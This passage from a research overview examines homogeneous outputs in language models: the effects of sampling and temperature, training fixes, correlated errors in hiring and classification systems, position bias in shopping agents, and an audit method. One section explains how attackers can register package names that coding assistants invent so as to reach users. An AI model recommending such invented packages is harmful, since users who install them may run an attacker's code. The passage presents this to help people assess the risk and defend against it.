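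The string can also vary open-ended answers, though less directly. Misaki and Akiba tested DeepSeek-R1 on the curated part of NoveltyBench, with eight responses per prompt. An ordinary prompt that asked for diverse output averaged 4.70 distinct responses, and the string method averaged 6.19. For creative requests, the model often made a template and used different parts of the string to fill it in. This suggests that the model could already produce more varied answers but lacked a way to choose among them.

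### What temperature can and can't change

Raising the temperature is a simpler remedy where the provider allows it. On the same NoveltyBench prompts, raising it from 0.6 to 1.0 increased the number of distinct responses from 4.70 to 5.57. The benchmark's utility score also rose, from 5.17 to 6.03. This is slightly above the string method's 5.92, so a moderate increase can help without an obvious loss of quality.

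However, temperature acts on one token at a time, and the token that determines the idea may be much more certain than the tokens that determine the wording. Suppose the word "river" is a million times as likely as "thief" after "Time is a". At a temperature of 2, it is still 1,000 times as likely. Later in the sentence, "winding" might be twice as likely as "flowing", and the same temperature reduces that ratio to 1.4. The wording becomes more varied, but nearly all the sentences are still about rivers.

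High temperatures also give more probability to tokens that make no sense. Each may be extremely unlikely, but there are a great many of them. Suppose 100 sensible tokens evenly share 99.9% of the probability, and 50,000 nonsensical ones evenly share the remaining 0.1%. This table shows what happens over 100 tokens if the probabilities are the same at every step.

| Temperature | Chance of an unsuitable token at each step | Chance that 100 tokens include none |
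|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 0.9% | 41% |
| 1.5 | 7.4% | 0.05% |

One bad token can lead to others because the model continues from whatever text it has. Top-p and min-p cut off unlikely tokens to prevent this, but they may also remove the first word of an unusual idea. When Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, verbalized sampling balanced variety and quality better than ordinary requests did. Verbalized sampling can also be combined with temperature changes.

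Temperature can't correct a wrong ranking either. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, to flip a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Raising the temperature would move this towards 0.5 and lowering it towards 1, so no setting can bring it near 0.005.

### Fine-tuning on the target distribution

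Training can change the ranking. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers from three large social surveys. They compared each model with people by the collision gap, which is the model's collision probability (the chance that two answers match) minus people's. The gap is positive when the model's answers match too often (mode collapse) and negative when they match too rarely. The paper reports its results as the ratio of the two probabilities, so 1 is correct and 2 means that the model's answers match twice as often as people's.

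Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey. Qwen3.5-2B was closest to 1. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, every model had a median ratio within 10% of 1 on every survey. One survey's test had 18,270 combinations of question and demographic group, about six for every training example, so the models can't have learned each distribution separately and must have learned something more general about how much answers vary.

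Smaller training sets sometimes made concentration worse. Early in fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on the US General Social Survey rose to 2.22 before it recovered. Sampling error helps explain this. Suppose a model learns a fair coin by copying the frequencies in ten flips. Its probability of heads is correct on average across many such training sets, but any one set will probably be lopsided. As a result, two of the model's answers will match 55% of the time on average, instead of 50%. With 1,000 flips, they will match 50.05% of the time.

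A model that starts out too varied can also stay that way if there is too little data. Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of Python programs written by four models with that of human solutions. The median ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64. Both Qwen models were below 1, meaning their programs were more varied than the human ones, and both Gemma models were above 1. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four closer to 1. Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have been mistakes, because the human programs had all passed the problem's tests, while the models' programs only had to be readable as Python.

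A ratio of 1 is only a partial success, because a model can have the right amount of variety but the wrong answers. The proof by Skobelev and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows that the collision gap is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the model, a measure of how badly the model predicts the target's answers. This limit is loose unless the predictions are very good. At a divergence of 0.01, if two people agree 30% of the time, two of the model's answers could still agree from 20% to 40% of the time.

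### Rewarding each response

Supervised fine-tuning needs many examples from the target distribution or a list of its probabilities. Arabi and colleagues instead used GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above their group's average. Their first difficulty was choosing the reward. Scoring the whole group on how closely it matches the target gives every answer the same score, so none is above average and the model learns nothing.

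They solved this by giving each response its own reward:

2 × (q(x) − p(x))

where q(x) is the target probability of the response's outcome x, and p(x) is the share of the other responses with that outcome. Suppose the target is a fair coin and five responses contain four heads and one tails. For each heads response, three of the other four are heads, so its reward is 2 × (0.5 − 0.75), or −0.5. For the tails response, none of the others is tails, so its reward is 2 × (0.5 − 0), or 1. The average is −0.2. After GRPO subtracts it, each heads response has −0.3 and the tails response has 1.2, so training makes tails more likely.

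The size of the reward matters as well as its sign. When one response in a group of 64 gives an outcome with a target probability of 0.001, the other 63 usually don't. A reward based only on whether the outcome is too rare or too common will therefore usually encourage it, until its probability reaches about 0.011. The full reward is tiny when the outcome is absent from the other responses and strongly negative when it is present. This prevents the outcome from becoming too common.

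About an hour of training on one graphics processor reduced the small Qwen model's probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041 for a coin that should land heads with probability 0.005. The result was still about eight times the target. Arabi and colleagues then tested 100 targets from five families of distributions that were not in the training data. They measured excess distance, which is the total variation distance from the target minus the distance a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests instruction following.

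| Method | Median excess distance | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the stated probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for each response | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The new reward did best and barely changed the model's other abilities, but it removed only 36% of the excess distance. It worked better when the training was closer to the task. Training on opinion questions and simulated draws of coloured balls removed 80% to 92% of the excess on new prompts of the same kinds, and 61% to 72% on a book-preference task that the model hadn't seen. This training also lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points. Training could also overshoot, leaving the model's draws far too spread out on some bell-shaped targets.

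These experiments cover one small model and requests with a limited set of possible outcomes. Rewarding variety in stories would require a way to judge whether two stories share an idea, as well as a target for how often each idea should appear. *PRISM* (2026) trains models to produce several kinds of correct solution on demand in mathematics and programming, and reports that this keeps their attempts varied during later reinforcement learning. Those tasks avoid part of the problem because a program can check the answers.

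### Missing outcomes and missing choices

The prompting results suggest that models retain at least some of the less common outcomes after post-training. GPT-4o can list most of the correct answers to a simple question, and Tulu 3 wrote much more varied poems with a different prompt. The string method's results suggest that outputs are concentrated partly because models lack a usable way to choose at random, at least for dice, coins and other stated distributions. Raising the temperature has had limited success, which suggests that the model's probabilities are often wrong in ways that flattening them can't fix.

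The small Qwen model could usually name the type of distribution and its parameters, but when it listed outcomes with probabilities, the lists had a median total variation distance of 0.71 from the target. It evidently couldn't turn a correct description into correct numbers, so drawing from its lists would not have helped. Fine-tuning reduced the error, but this improvement doesn't by itself show whether the model lacked an outcome beforehand, because training can add new outcomes as well as make existing ones more likely.

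The evidence shows that models can produce more varied stories and metaphors than they usually do, but not that they can produce most of what people would. Researchers could test this on an open-weight model by collecting good human ideas that never appear in its samples and calculating the probability the model assigns to each. Better prompting or decoding might bring out ideas that are improbable but still clearly more probable than nonsense, while ideas no more probable than nonsense would probably require training.

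It's unclear whether any major chat product uses these methods by default. Zhang, Yu and colleagues published screenshots from October 2025 in which Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all told the same joke about coffee. This is slight evidence against default use at the time, because three products that each drew from a varied list would be unlikely to agree. But the screenshots show only one reply per product, and the models have since changed. Some of OpenAI's models accept only a temperature of 1, which leaves sampling on, so *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes too far in claiming that deployment practice insists on a single reproducible output. Providers have a reason not to use verbalized sampling for every request, because they would have to pay for five answers to show one.

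## Decision systems: hiring, shopping, recommendations and software choices

Systems that screen job applicants or pick products have only a few possible outputs, so these are easier to count than the ideas in a story. As with text, an average such as the error rate or the share of instructions followed can hide how concentrated the outputs are.

### Rejections that fall on the same people

Suppose three employers use different software to screen the same 1,000 qualified applicants, and each system wrongly rejects 20% of them. The table shows how many applicants get each number of rejections.

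| Errors of the three systems | No rejections | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 800 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Independent | 512 | 384 | 96 | 8 |
| Never on the same applicant | 400 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

Every employer sees 80% accuracy in all three rows, but identical errors shut 20% of applicants out of every job, compared with 0.8% (0.2³) for independent errors.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, introduced a way to measure whether commercial systems fail on the same cases. They recorded which systems got each test case wrong, then compared how often all the systems failed together with how often they would if their errors were independent. The data came from HAPI, an audit that ran 11 standard datasets through commercial services every year from 2020 to 2022. It covered three services,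 from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, for each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands, and judging whether a text was positive or negative.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong if errors were independent | All three wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| FER+ (faces) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
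| WAIMAI (text) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

The third column is the product of the three services' error rates. All three failed together more often than this in all 11 datasets. On WAIMAI, the most accurate service got 11.0% of the texts wrong, and both of the others also failed on more than half of those.

Improving one service did little to reduce the errors it shared with the others. Amazon's error rate on WAIMAI fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, a net gain of 303 correctly classified texts. The new version corrected 78 texts that both other services got wrong, but it also began to fail on 78 others that they got wrong, so the number of shared failures did not fall. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, cases that both other services got wrong made up 27% of the errors a service could have fixed, but only 10% of its actual improvement.

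Systems can fail on the same cases without sharing technology, because some cases are harder than others. Toups and colleagues could fit the data by assuming that about a quarter of cases were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average. In the example of the three employers, each would wrongly reject 70% of the hard quarter and about 3% of everyone else, which still averages 20%. Even if the systems' errors were independent within each group, all three would wrongly reject the same 8.6% of applicants, over ten times the 0.8% in the simple calculation. Assuming independence across all applicants therefore sets a very low baseline. Toups and colleagues chose it anyway because what counts as hard depends on who is judging, and because someone whom every system fails suffers the same consequences whatever the cause.

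People can also fail on the same cases. In a second analysis, two dermatologists and two well-known models judged whether the skin lesions in 656 images were malignant. The dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'. But the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have by chance if their failures were independent for the darkest skin tones, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Two dermatologists and two models are too few to support general claims about doctors and software, but the comparison shows why an auditor shouldn't assume that human decisions are independent.

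The HAPI services were commercial products at the time, which makes these results more realistic than most. But the results came from test datasets, so they don't show how many customers tried all three services and found that none worked. The data also predate today's chat assistants.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

An employer that uses a different language model from its competitors may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this, starting with public results from 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Models that picked at random among the wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. In another collection, with 349 models and more options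 per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

These baselines are too low, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. If 70% of errors went to one option, 20% to another and 10% to the third, two independent models would choose the same wrong option 54% of the time when both erred (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). The 60% figure therefore shows that models' errors are concentrated, but much of the agreement could come from questions that have one especially plausible wrong answer.

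Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design, so employers who each buy the best model from a different supplier may still get similar errors. Part of this trend could be an artefact, because the questions that accurate models still get wrong may be the ones with a very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same error.

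Shared mistakes can also distort evaluations. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grader scored too high because the errors they shared with it counted as correct.

They then simulated hiring with 60 real résumés, 30 real job descriptions and 20 models from five companies. Every employer advertised the same job and interviewed the top 25% of applicants, however it ranked them. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a mix of language models, about 20% got none. If they all used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because they would all interview the same people.

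Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so it isn't necessarily a fault that nobody interviewed them. Employers also respond to one another. If the top-ranked applicant receives 30 offers and accepts one, the other 29 employers have to choose someone else. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second simulation in which 30 employers each hired one of the 60 applicants. The same number of people got jobs however similar the rankings were. Those who were hired got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model, because the highest-ranked applicants had offers from everyone and could take their favourite.

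The results for employers were mixed. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) credit the standard theoretical work, Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), with showing that common hiring algorithms could reduce overall welfare in the labour market. One reason is that an employer with a different ranking can spot a good applicant whom others overlook. The simulation partly supports this. Among the markets that used language models, applicants whom people had rated highly were least likely to find a job when every employer used the same randomly chosen model. But employers did best with the latest model from each company. These models made more similar errors than a random mix, though their greater accuracy evidently outweighed the loss of variety.

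### Better selection and more shared rejection

Bone and colleagues tested whether post-training makes models' hiring decisions more alike. They compared the base and post-trained versions of ten open models from ten companies, including Google, Alibaba and Mistral. In each test, a model saw a job and two invented candidates, and chose which to invite for an interview. The researchers built the jobs and candidates from data on real vacancies and careers in 76 occupations. They then varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. Each model considered each version 20 times, with that candidate listed first in half of the trials.

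The usual measure of quality improved after post-training. How well the candidates' skills, degrees and job titles matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% in the post-trained models'. But Bone and colleagues also compared each candidate's results across the ten models, and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models chose them less than half the time. The share of excluded candidates rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% after post-training.

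If each model independently had an even chance of favouring either candidate, about 1% of candidates would be excluded. If all ten models always agreed on the better candidate, about 50% would be, because every pair has a loser. We would therefore expect exclusions to rise as models get better at recognising the stronger candidate. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the rise from 5.6% to 17.3% to this improvement, so the rise isn't evidence of an equal increase in wrongful rejections.

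The differences by age are harder to justify, because changing names and dates didn't change a candidate's listed skills. Post-training made models 3.6% less likely to choose older candidates, and eight of the ten models moved in this direction. Among the post-trained models, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. In checkpoints of AI2's Olmo models, the age bias grew mainly during supervised fine-tuning, which also brought the largest improvement in matching candidates to jobs.

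Whether post-training makes inequality worse, as Bone and colleagues say, depends on the measure. Exclusion rates across the eight combinations of race, gender and age ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% for the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% for the post-trained ones. The gap between the highest and lowest rates grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, while the ratio between them fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

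### When consistency is fairer

Random variation would spread rejections more widely, but it is unfair in other ways. If two applicants are equally good and a tool accepts one because of a random draw, the rejected applicant has a reasonable complaint. Randomness also favours people who can apply more often. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, when employers ranked people at random, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who sent one. When every employer used the same model, they were about twice as likely. Consistent decisions reduced the advantage of having the time and money to send many applications.

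This argument works best when the shared judgement is right. An applicant whom one employer misjudges can apply to another, but if every employer makes the same mistake, further applications won't help. When a decision has one clearly correct answer, every system should give it, and variety would only add errors. Agreement does damage when many systems share an irrelevant preference, such as one for younger graduates.

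### Shopping assistants in a mock shop

Shopping assistants now choose products for some customers, and developers can easily test whether they follow instructions. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants could stay within a budget or find a particular colour or brand. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made no errors, and Claude Sonnet 4 made errors only on colour, in 3.8% of attempts. These results are little help in predicting which product an assistant will buy when several meet the request.

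The researchers built a mock online shop that showed eight real products from Amazon in two rows of four. In each of eight categories, such as staplers and washing machines, they asked for a product that would suit a typical person. They repeated each request 1,000 times, shuffling the products every time, and treated each product's share of purchases as its market share.

The models often preferred different products. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for each of the other two models. Some staplers never sold. Purchases were noticeably concentrated but did not collapse completely. Even when one product has a 45% share, the effective number of products can be as high as 5.8 out of eight, depending on how the other purchases were divided.

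To find out what drove the choices, Allouah and colleagues also randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored". They fitted a model that scores each product on these features and its position, then converts the scores into purchase probabilities with the softmax formula. The fitted model can be used to predict each position's share of purchases if all eight products were identical. Each share would be 12.5% if position didn't matter.

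| Model | Favourite position | Share | Least favoured position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second | 27% | Bottom row, first | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first | 37% | Bottom row, third | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third | 20% | Bottom row, second | 6% |

Shuffling product positions can therefore hide concentration. If the eight identical products changed places for every customer, each would get 12.5% of GPT-4.1's purchases, but if every customer saw the same page, the product in the top left corner would get 37%. This is the same problem as pooling answers to different prompts, because the page layout is part of the prompt. The market shares from the shuffled pages may understate how concentrated purchases would be in a shop with a fixed order.

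Other features also had large effects. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Raising the average rating by only 0.1 increased the chance to between 15% and 20%. The models' sensitivity to price was broadly similar to published estimates for people.

Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude or GPT-4.1, and only changed the pattern for Gemini. Telling them to prioritise price as well made price matter much more and reduced the effect of the badge. Customers' instructions could therefore make purchases more varied if their preferences differ, or less varied if they all want the cheapest product.

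*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, an experiment in a realistic web shop, also found that prices, ratings and persuasive messages substantially shifted agents' choices. Such sensitivity can cause concentration, a separate effect, when many agents see the same cue.

### New versions and new favourites

Allouah and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with the same products after Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model's favourites often changed. The leading brand went from TORCHSTAR to SUNMORY in office lamps and from Cottonelle to Angel Soft in toilet paper. The Fitbit Versa's share of watch choices fell by 25.1 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the two versions' choices in that category was at least 0.25. The model's slight preference for the bottom row also changed to a preference for the top row.

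A market can therefore look varied over several years even if one product dominates at any given time. A seller might lose much of its sales overnight because of an update that didn't change how well the assistant follows instructions.

Sellers can also influence which products become favourites. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 rewrote the title of one randomly chosen product per category without inventing any features. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but a quarter did, and the largest effect was a 23.6-percentage-point increase in the product's share. Only one seller changed its title in each test, so the effect could be much smaller if every seller did the same.

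### From the mock shop to the market

It is hard to say whether this concentration is a fault. The prompt gave no preferences and asked what would suit a typical person, so an assistant that always bought the best all-round product would be doing what was asked. Allouah and colleagues did not run the same test on people, who also respond to position and badges. The strongest evidence of a fault is the large effect of position on the choice, because moving a product on the page doesn't make it better for the customer.

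*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes Amazon's Rufus, ChatGPT's shopping feature and Google's AI Mode as first retrieving products and then recommending some of them. The mock shop reproduces only the second stage, with the assistant choosing from a fixed page. Purchases could be more varied than in the experiment if the first stage finds different products for different customers, or less varied if it keeps returning the same few. A test of the second stage wouldn't detect that narrowing. Real assistants may also have access to a customer's budget and past purchases.

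*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) comes a little closer to a live market, because its simulated customers used Rufus itself. All of them added a product to the cart at least once, so the completion rate looked excellent. But they chose different products from human shoppers, and in tasks where they were free to buy nothing, they still added a product in 76 of 80 sessions. They also described the experience more positively than human shoppers did, and with less variation. This uniformity comes from the simulated customers, so it is weak evidence about what Rufus recommends to people.

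*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that early evidence points to more uniform demand from agents than from people, and that the effects on whole markets have been little studied. That seems fair. The models in the mock shop are also more than a year old, and their successors may favour different products and have different position biases.

### Variety for each buyer and across all buyers

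Online shops used recommendation systems long before they had chat assistants. A common method, collaborative filtering, recommends products that similar customers bought or viewed. It can give each person more variety while making everyone's purchases more alike.

Suppose 100 customers each split their purchases evenly between two books that nobody else buys. The effective number of books is 2 for each customer and 200 for the shop. A recommender then leads them all to split their purchases evenly among the same five bestsellers. The effective number rises from 2 to 5 for each customer but falls from 200 to 5 for the shop. A customer survey would show people buying a wider range of books, and only an analysis of total sales would reveal the concentration.

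The best-known evidence on real purchases is Lee and Hosanagar's *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (2019), a randomised field experiment at a large North American retailer. Collaborative filtering, which learns from the behaviour of other customers, reduced variety across all sales, but the variety each person bought didn't necessarily fall and could even rise. Because customers were spending their own money, this is stronger evidence about a market than any mock shop can provide. But the experiment tested an older kind of recommender, and a language model that reads product pages might behave differently.

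An assistant may also do the opposite, always sending Anna to one restaurant and Ben to another, so an evaluator has to measure how much the answers vary both for each user and across users.

### Languages and libraries

Coding assistants choose which programming language and libraries (collections of existing code) to use. Tests of correctness mostly don't measure these choices.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models consistently preferred well-established libraries to newer ones that were rapidly gaining users. The models also strongly favoured Python, even for tasks where another language might be better. Every model in the study showed a similar pattern, which suggests that it comes from training on public code and on benchmarks that mostly use Python.

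An established library is often the right choice, since it probably has better documentation and more people to fix its faults. Python is also convenient for someone who knows no other language. The concentration is easier to criticise when the request describes a need that Python meets badly. Even sensible choices can create a shared risk, because a security flaw in one popular library would affect every program that uses it.

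### Invented packages

Coding assistants sometimes tell users to install packages that don't exist. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) defines a hallucinated package as one the model couldn't have seen in training because nobody had registered it before the training data ended, even if someone registered it later. An attacker who guesses the name of an unregistered package can register a package under that name and put harmful code in it.

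The usual measure of package hallucination is the share of recommended packages that are invented. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) calculates this share for each prompt and also pooled over all packages, which gives more weight to prompts that produce long lists. The pooled rate was 24.7% across eight models writing Python with ordinary settings. Some of the models were very small, so the rate for leading commercial assistants could be quite different.

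Neither version of the rate shows whether the same names recur. Suppose 1,000 users make the same request and 200 of them are told to install an invented package. An attacker who registers one invented name can reach all 200 users if they were given the same name, but only one if each was given a different name. The rate is 20% in both cases, but the risk differs greatly, as it did with passwords that coding agents made up.

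This also means a lower rate isn't always safer. In the same study, greedy decoding reduced the pooled rate from 24.7% to 19.3%. But greedy decoding should give everyone who sends a particular prompt the same reply. If that reply contains an invented package, an attacker can find its name by sending the prompt once.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025) studied invented package names in widely used programming languages and reported that some recur when a model receives the same prompt again. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) adds that the rates and patterns of invention depended on the model, its size and the programming language.

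*WildCode Revisited* (2025) appears to disagree, but the two findings are compatible. It sent coding requests from real chatbot conversations to five newer models, whose replies used 403 different Python modules, 47 of them invented. It concludes that newer models mostly make one-off errors instead of converging on a single invented name. However, the requests came from many different conversations, and a name that is rare across all of them could still appear almost every time someone repeats one particular request. The newer result makes it less likely that an attacker could catch large numbers of unrelated users by registering one invented name, but an attacker could still target a common request.

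## How to test a live system

An outsider who wants to know whether a live system concentrates its answers can audit it in seven steps:

1. Decide which differences between outputs matter for the task.
2. Choose the reference distribution.
3. Collect outputs in fresh sessions through the product people use.
4. Sort the outputs into outcomes and check the sorting by hand.
5. Report how the outcomes are distributed for each prompt, with the uncertainty.
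6. Compare the results with a matched baseline.
7. Repeat the audit after each model update.

### Differences that matter

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) divides requests into eight kinds, each with its own standard for when two replies differ in a way users would care about.

| Kind of request | Example | Differences that count |
|---|---|---|
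| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Many correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | Which option |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Method |
| Open design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Strategy |
| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Factual perspective |
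| Creative writing | A riddle | Creative elements, such as tone or theme |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Viewpoint |

It is safer for a person to assign these categories. When Jain and colleagues had models do it, commercial models were correct about 85% of the time and open-weight models about half the time.

One request may also need consistency in some respects and variety in others. Dhingra gives the example of someone asking how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about doses and drug interactions should be the same every time, but the reply should offer a range of treatments. An auditor would have to score consistency and variety separately. People may also disagree about which differences count. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* proposes a framework that lets the people with a stake in a system supply their own context and values.

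After defining the category, the auditor has to decide separately how often each outcome should occur. Mexico and Equatorial Guinea are both Spanish-speaking countries, but that doesn't mean an assistant should name them equally often. The auditor should choose this reference distribution before seeing any outputs, because almost any set of outputs will look wrong against some reference. If no reference is defensible, the auditor can still report the concentration without calling it a fault.

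### Collecting the outputs

Wang and colleagues developed a way to collect replies from chat pages. They rotated their five runs among several accounts with the same settings and subscription, all on one network. They used a new browser profile for each run and a new chat for each question. They submitted each question to the API and the chat page within seconds, so that an update was unlikely to affect only one of them. They sent at most 150 questions every three hours to respect the providers' limits and avoid triggering bot detection. They have released their software.

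These controls make the results easier to interpret but less typical of ordinary use, so an auditor should also collect a sample from accounts with memory, tools and some history. The auditor can then vary the wording, the order of any options, the language and the account, one at a time. The auditor should keep the results for each version separate, because pooling them can hide concentration.

Even careful testers can't always control which system answers. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared replies to 50 health questions from ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. They also selected ChatGPT's health feature for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight all concerned someone else's health. In addition, the copy button for GPT-5.4 left out a short preamble that users see. An auditor should therefore save everything on the screen, along with the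 date, account and model name.

### Sorting outputs into outcomes

Each automatic method of comparing outputs has its own blind spots.

| Method | How it compares outputs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Checks whether the texts are identical | The same answer in different words |
| N-gram overlap | Counts the short word sequences they share | Paraphrases, and whether a shared phrase matters |
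| Embedding similarity | Compares vectors that represent their meaning | Whether a high score reflects a shared idea or only a shared topic |
| Vendi score | Turns all the pairwise similarities into an effective number | Whatever the similarity measure misses |
| Labels from a language model | Assigns each output to an outcome | Distinctions that the labelling model overlooks |

Jain and colleagues compared several methods with human judgements of whether 105 pairs of GPT-4o replies were meaningfully different. They correlated each method's results with the majority view of eleven people. The correlations were between 0.90 and 0.94 for three language models acting as judges, 0.78 for embeddings and 0.63 for a measure of shared vocabulary.

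The judges had an advantage because Jain and colleagues told them what kind of request each pair answered. Their lead was less clear for creative writing, where their correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, compared with 0.79 for embeddings. That category had only 15 pairs, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues add that judges give higher ratings to text that resembles their own, and that ratings change with the wording of the instructions. Labels from a language model seem the best starting point for most open-ended tasks, but they need a human check.

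The Vendi score is meant to measure how many different outputs there are, but it can undercount them when similarity is measured with embeddings. To calculate it, the table of similarities between all pairs of outputs is divided by the number of outputs. The score is the exponential of the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues (numbers that describe how the outputs spread over independent directions). If pairs with the same outcome have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have 0, the score equals the ordinary effective number. But with embeddings, replies with different ideas often have a similarity of about 0.7. A hundred replies with a hundred different ideas, all 0.7 similar to one another, would have a Vendi score of only 7.2.

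Length and house style could also inflate similarity. If two 40-word replies have no words in common and the product adds the same 40-word closing to both, half the words in each reply will match, although the answers are as different as before. Shared style can also raise the similarity between embeddings. If a component shared by all replies makes up 70% of each vector's squared length, and the rest points in unrelated directions, every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.7.

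Chat products add text of this kind. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.3's replies averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the API. Replies included an invitation to continue in 98% of ChatGPT runs and 71% of API runs.

It's unclear how much a model's style affects embedding similarity in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues found that replies to unrelated prompts had a similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. Style therefore adds almost nothing when the topics differ, but it might add more when the topic is the same. An auditor can reduce any effect of style by removing stock openings and closings and comparing only the parts that contain the answer.

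Finally, two people should label a random sample of outputs without seeing the automatic labels, because even small error rates can distort measures of concentration. If an assistant always recommends the same company but 5% of the labels are wrong at random, two outputs will appear to match only about 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues reviewed 1,280 answers their software had extracted and agreed with 98.7% of them. The auditor also needs to decide how to label refusals and replies that list several options, preferably before collecting any data.

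### A worked example

Suppose an assistant recommends moving companies in 30 cities, each with 20 equally suitable companies. For each city, an auditor asks for one recommendation 100 times, 20 times from each of five accounts. At Wang and colleagues' pace, the 3,000 requests would take 60 hours. The auditor compares the results with an even split, in which each company would come up about five times.

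In one city, 28 of the assistant's 100 recommendations go to one company. The next 15 companies get 15, 10, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, and four get none.

| Measure | This city | Average if the assistant chose evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Top share | 28% | 9% |
| Effective number of companies | 10.4 | 18.2 |
| Collision probability | 0.126 | 0.050 |
| Estimated probability of unseen companies | 3% | 0.6% |
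| Total variation distance from an even split | 0.44 | 0.17 |

The last column matters because even a fair assistant's 100 recommendations would almost never split evenly among the companies. If the auditor compared the top share with 5% or the effective number with 20, a fair assistant would look concentrated. A standard correction for the effective number adds (companies seen − 1) / (2 × draws) to the entropy. This raises the city's figure from 10.4 to 11.2 and the fair assistant's average to about 20. The collision probability needs no correction because it is the share of pairs of recommendations that match.

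The auditor should also report the uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval for the top share runs from about 20% to 38%. Each of the four missing companies could still have a true share of up to about 3%, so the audit can't establish that the assistant never recommends them.

To test whether an assistant spreads its recommendations evenly, the auditor can count the pairs of recommendations that match. A hundred recommendations contain 4,950 pairs, of which 247.5 would match on average under even choice, with a standard deviation of 15.3. Even choice would produce at least 276 matches only about 5% of the time. This city has 622, so chance is not a plausible explanation. In this design, the pair count is equivalent to the chi-square test.

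Milder concentration is harder to detect. If one company had a 15% share and the others split the rest evenly, the test would detect it about 40% of the time with 50 requests, 70% with 100 and over 90% with 200.

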